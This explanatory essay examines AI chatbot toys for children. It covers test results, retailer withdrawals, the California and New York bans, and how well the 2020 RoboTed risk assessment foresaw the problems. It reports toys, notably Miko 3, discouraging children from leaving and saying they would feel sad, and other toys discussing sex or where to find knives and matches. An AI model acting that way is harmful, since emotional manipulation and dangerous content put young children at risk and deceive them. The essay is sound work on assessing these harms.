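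Other organisations found similar faults. Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, tested three toys and judged 27% of their responses unsuitable for children, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). These responses involved problems such as self-harm, drugs and unsafe role play. TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the Contixo Pixie Paw, a plush cat for children as young as three, described firing squads and massacres when NBC News tested it.

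*AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the BBC's test of two toys in November 2026. A reporter asked My Baby Bunny, a £75 plush toy, how babies are made. When she asked it to define "sexual", it apparently misheard her. It replied as if she were in danger of harming herself and told her to call the emergency services. The BBC could not find out who made the toy, so nobody could explain the reply. The second toy, Curio's Grem, referred sensitive questions to adults.

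These tests show what the toys can say, but not how often a child would hear it. The testers were looking for failures, they chose which toys to buy, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Murray and colleagues describe their results as a sample of the toys' responses and concede that a child is unlikely to ask some of their questions. A family that tried AI toys for a week noticed no worrying remarks, according to News Made Clear's *AI toy gives unexpected self-harm response in BBC test* (2026), but one family's week is too little evidence to reassure anyone. The testers established that the hazards exist but did not study whether any child had come to harm.

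### Withdrawals and bans

Amazon, Target, Walmart and Macy's stopped selling the Pixie Paw after NBC News sent its findings to retailers, TechSpot reports. Amazon and Walmart also dropped the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs panda. Macy's said it had received no customer complaints about the toys it removed, so a shop that relied on complaints would have kept selling them.

On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed that they were safe. Amazon then removed toys from eight brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay, and said it requires sellers to get its approval before selling AI toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists the brands, which include Alilo, GoLabs, Miko and Curio. Miko's and Curio's toys had refused to answer most of PIRG's dangerous questions.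 Fairplay complained that Amazon had missed a few AI toys and that it was unclear how the approval process would work.

Two US states have passed temporary bans.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Length | Four years | Five years |
| Toys covered | Certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 | Certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under |

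New York can fine violators up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*). The state's ban covers manufacture, distribution and sale. California's legislature wanted time to update its safety rules before these toys reached more children, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced the bill. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1. The Legislature's bill analysis lists two opponents, the California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California. Neither state's ban took effect in time for Christmas 2026.

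Britain has not banned AI toys. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, reports that 52 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the business secretary to use his existing powers to stop sales until companies can prove the toys are safe. The government was already investigating another plush bunny, which had given sexual answers to an adult posing as a young child. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reports that campaigners had found at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

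### RoboTed's hazards and the real toys

Winfield and Winkle listed 13 hazards for RoboTed. The table compares five of them with what people later found in real toys and robots, and adds two problems missing from the list.

| Hazard in the 2020 list | What people later found | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Miko 3 gave children "gems" for playing every day and sometimes discouraged testers from leaving | Close |
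| Deception | Miko 3 told a tester it would feel very sad if she went away | Close |
| Weak security | One company left 68,000 robots open to remote takeover, according to a TechSpot headline | Close |
| Loss of privacy | Toys listened to nearby conversations, and one took unexpected photos | Partial |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody could explain My Baby Bunny's reply about self-harm | Partial |
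| Not listed | Toys discussed sex and told testers where to find knives and matches | Missed |
| Not listed | Miko 3 suggested content that required a paid subscription | Missed |

The privacy match is only partial because Winfield and Winkle worried about thieves stealing a child's pictures and recordings, while the testers objected to how much the toys collected. Transparency is also a partial match. A data logger like the one proposed for RoboTed could have shown whether My Baby Bunny misheard the question, but somebody would still have had to find the bunny's manufacturer.

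The tests provide little evidence about the other eight hazards, such as tripping, over-trust and unrecyclable parts. PIRG's AI tests did not cover most of them. A hazard that no one tested for cannot be counted as a correct prediction or a false alarm.

The assessment had five matches and two misses, but some of the matches required little foresight. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a doll that talked to children over the internet, went on sale in 2015 and was later withdrawn after a public outcry over hacking and privacy. Noel and Amanda Sharkey had written about the dangers of robot nannies in 2010, and Winfield and Winkle cite their paper for the hazard of addiction. The list therefore shows that an assessment can collect known dangers and apply them to a new product. This is useful, since many toymakers failed to do it, but it is different from predicting new dangers.

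Changes in technology can also make a once-sensible safeguard ineffective. Winfield and Winkle suggested that RoboTed should use the parents' voices in child-minder mode, so that the child would know when they were listening. The bunny under investigation in Britain had a "voice cloning" option that let it speak in a parent's voice. A child who owned both toys could no longer take her mother's voice as a sign that her mother was listening.

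### Did the method fail, or did the technology change?

The most serious omission is the risk that a toy might say something dangerous or unsuitable. This became one of the main complaints about AI toys, and it was relevant to RoboTed from the beginning because the toy had a chatbot.

The technology of the time explains part of the gap. Hello Barbie's replies came from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so a designer could read every line before the doll went on sale. Modern toys generate new sentences, and their makers rely on guardrails that can fail. The RoboTed assessment's advice on deception seems to assume the older kind of control. The designer is supposed to make sure that the bear never says "I like you", which is easy with a script but difficult with a language model that can express affection in countless ways.

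But the hazard was already familiar in 2020. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch because it was posting racist abuse on Twitter. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon's Alexa had told a customer to kill his foster parents. Anyone considering the worst things a talking bear could say might have thought of these cases.

Winfield and Winkle warn that their method is subjective, can't be guaranteed to expose every risk, and depends on a team's willingness to think critically and creatively. The omission is consistent with that warning, but almost any omission would be, so the warning isn't evidence that the method works.

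A more structured search might have done better. For example, an EHAZOP team could have applied the guide words "in addition" to RoboTed's storytelling. The child can interrupt a story to ask a question, so the team might have considered what would happen if she asked about something other than the story and the bear answered. An FMEA of the speech recognition would almost certainly have included mishearing, which seems to have caused My Baby Bunny's strange reply. Miko 3 also misheard its own name as "CS GO", a violent video game, and began to talk about the game. The second omission in the table occurred because Winfield and Winkle had dropped BS 8611's heading for commercial hazards.

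These explanations come from people who already know what went wrong. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who have learned the outcome of an event overestimate how predictable it was. RoboTed is also a single example that two people worked out in a short paper to illustrate a method. It is interesting now because AI toys have caused problems. If they had turned out harmless, few people would have gone back to check the list for false alarms.

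### Have toymakers carried out assessments?

None of the toymakers in these tests appears to have published an ethical risk assessment, though some may have done one privately. Miko told Giella that its robot outperforms leading general-purpose models on its internal child-safety benchmarks, and that it holds a children's privacy certificate. A benchmark measures how often a toy fails on a chosen set of questions, and a hazard assessment would help choose them. One such question is what the robot does when a child wants to play with her friends. In 2025, Miko 3 sometimes responded by playing a nursery rhyme video.

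FoloToy's audit came after PIRG's test, when the company had already sold the bear. The audit did lead to changes that held up in 2026.

The toys' failures are therefore not evidence against ethical risk assessment, and may show what happens without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare toys whose makers had carried out assessments with similar toys whose makers had not. New European toy safety rules, which apply from August 2030, may eventually provide the assessed toys, because they require makers to assess the risks of connected toys to children's mental health.

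### Listing more harms

Researchers have run several experiments on whether tools help people think of possible harms. Most of the tools use language models or collections of past incidents.

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built *AHA!*, which combines types of AI failure with groups of people a system could affect. Each combination becomes a short, incomplete story, and crowd workers and a language model describe the harm that could follow. For the talking bear, one story might begin with the bear giving a wrong answer to a child who is home alone. The researchers collected 4,113 harms for five uses of AI. The crowd and the model together produced a more varied set than either alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI found harms in the results that they thought they would have missed. Some warned, however, that a team would have to spend its time reviewing a long list instead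 of thinking.

*Farsight*, by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), is a tool for developers to use while writing instructions for a language model. It shows news reports about similar systems that went wrong and suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study of 42 people who build prototypes with language models, those who had used the tool were better at identifying harms on their own afterwards. This suggests that they had learned something, which is a stronger result than a longer list of harms would be.

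*BLIP* (Pang et al., 2024) takes a similar approach, extracting the undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. In two studies with a total of 15 researchers, participants listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with BLIP than from memory or by searching the web.

Later tools draw on larger records. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) writes a risk report for an AI model from about 450,000 descriptions of other models and 600 real incidents. Fifty developers preferred its reports to the standard descriptions. In another study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between models more carefully with its help. Because the tool relies on past incidents, it should be good at warning a toymaker about a problem that has already affected other toys, but it is less likely to help with a harm that nobody has reported yet.

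A language model can also overlook some kinds of harm. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, compared general chatbot models with models trained on news reports about AI. A small model trained on the news generated descriptions of impacts that were about as good as those from the much larger GPT-4, while the general models left gaps in some categories of impact. A team that uses one chatbot to list hazards could therefore miss the same kind of hazard every time.

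### Predicting harms correctly

None of these experiments tested whether the predicted harms later occurred. The researchers measured how many harms people listed, how varied or plausible those harms were, or whether people found the tool useful. A longer list isn't necessarily better, since its quality depends on which harms it includes.

Suppose a toy will eventually cause eight kinds of harm. One team lists 10 hazards, four of which lead to harm. A second team uses a language model and lists 40, six of which lead to harm.

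| | Hazards listed | Correct | False alarms | Share of actual harms foreseen | Share of the list that was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 10 | 4 | 6 | 50% | 40% |
| Second team | 40 | 6 | 34 | 75% | 15% |

The second team foresaw two more harms, but it also had 34 false alarms to investigate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work each investigation takes and how bad the two harms are. If one of them is a child finding a box of matches, most people would accept the extra work. If an experiment reported only the length of the lists, the second team would appear to do four times as well.

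Even this calculation is unfair to successful assessments, because when a team foresees a harm and prevents it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by looking at similar products whose makers did not take the same precautions. The RoboTed assessment is slightly easier to check in this way because nobody built RoboTed, so Winfield and Winkle's precautions could not affect the toys that other companies went on to sell.

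Statements in research papers could provide a larger test. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began to require authors to describe how their work might affect society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of these statements. They covered matters such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Specific statements are easier to test later. For example, "this method could help employers to monitor their staff" could turn out to be right or wrong, but it is hard to imagine evidence against "this method could be misused".

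The analysis covered what the statements said and did not check whether their predictions came true. The statements are now six years old, so researchers could check the specific predictions. Tracing a harm to a single paper would be difficult, but they could at least check whether the kinds of harm described most often were also the ones that later occurred.

For products, a better test would begin before launch. Several teams would assess the same toys, with half of the teams using a structured method, and give their lists of hazards to an independent party. After a few years, judges who did not know which team wrote which list would compare the lists with test results, complaints and accident reports. The judges would need to look for every hazard on every list, because otherwise the result would depend on which hazards journalists happened to investigate.

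### Who should take part?

More assessors usually find more problems. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, asked people to look for design faults in computer screens and telephone services. Individuals found only 20 to 51% of the known problems, but groups of three to five did fairly well when their lists were combined. Similarly, each of the English research ethics committees missed most of the concerns that the others raised. The toymaker should therefore have people list hazards separately before they meet. It also needs people with different knowledge, because five engineers may all miss the same thing.

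Developers have to take part in the assessment, since outsiders often cannot tell how a toy works. Murray and colleagues could not determine exactly which language models powered two of the three toys they tested. But developers overlook problems in their own work, as Stanford's ethics panel often found.

The company that supplies the language model also has information that the toymaker needs, such as how its safeguards behave in long conversations, but it currently has little reason to get involved. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG signed up with AI companies as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." and built imitation teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes, with minimal vetting. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives companies tools to detect harmful content and requires them to keep minors safe. Murray and colleagues could not tell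 whether toymakers have to use these tools.

Psychologists can judge whether a robot's goodbye, such as Miko 3's, is likely to upset a five-year-old, while an engineer would have to guess. The evidence for including psychologists in risk assessments is mostly testimony, such as that of the team that assessed Purrble.

Parents and children notice things that experts may not. All three toys that PIRG tested would discuss religion. When asked whether the Bible really happened, Miko 3 described it as a mix of history and imagination. Some parents would be happy with that answer, but others would want to have the conversation themselves. A toymaker could not predict from technical knowledge alone which parents would object. The students in the EHAZOP workshop likewise spotted a cultural problem sooner than the method's developers had.

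Developers may also care about different things from the public. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 743 people in the US, 755 crowd workers and 175 AI practitioners. The practitioners considered values such as privacy and fairness less important than the representative sample did, and ranked the values in a different order. This suggests that a team of practitioners would rate some hazards lower than the people exposed to them would, though it doesn't show that the public predicts harm more accurately.

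Bystanders are easy to forget because they are not customers. Curio's toy Grok surprised PIRG's researchers by joining a conversation near it. In a home, it could join a conversation between the child's mother and a visiting aunt, neither of whom had agreed to talk to it. A toymaker could test for this by asking a few people who don't own the toy to spend an afternoon in a room with it.

Independent reviewers have the best record on AI toys. PIRG, journalists and campaigners exposed faults that the manufacturers had missed or tolerated, and some products improved afterwards. However, they tested toys already in shops. A toymaker could get the same scrutiny earlier by paying outsiders to attack a prototype for several weeks, including in hour-long conversations, and agreeing in advance to let them publish the results.

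### The pressure on in-house teams

An assessor who works for the toymaker may find that the hazard, a child's attachment to the toy, is also what the company is selling. Miko described its robot as "built to be your new best friend", and all four toys in PIRG's first test introduced themselves as a friend or buddy. An assessor who rated attachment as a high risk would be contradicting the company's advertising. Subscriptions add to the problem, because parents are more likely to keep paying if their child plays with the toy every day.

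Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists for *"That's important, but..."*. Most thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but they rarely did so. They had no established way of doing it, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly. The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed described companies that similarly reward launches.

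The recent bans and withdrawals give companies a reason to fear harm but little reason to assess it well, because a ban in New York or California applies to toys with excellent safeguards as well as to toys with none. Amazon's approval process could create a better incentive if it required an assessment, had outsiders check it and let the safer toys back on sale. Amazon would also have to publish its criteria so that toymakers could prepare.
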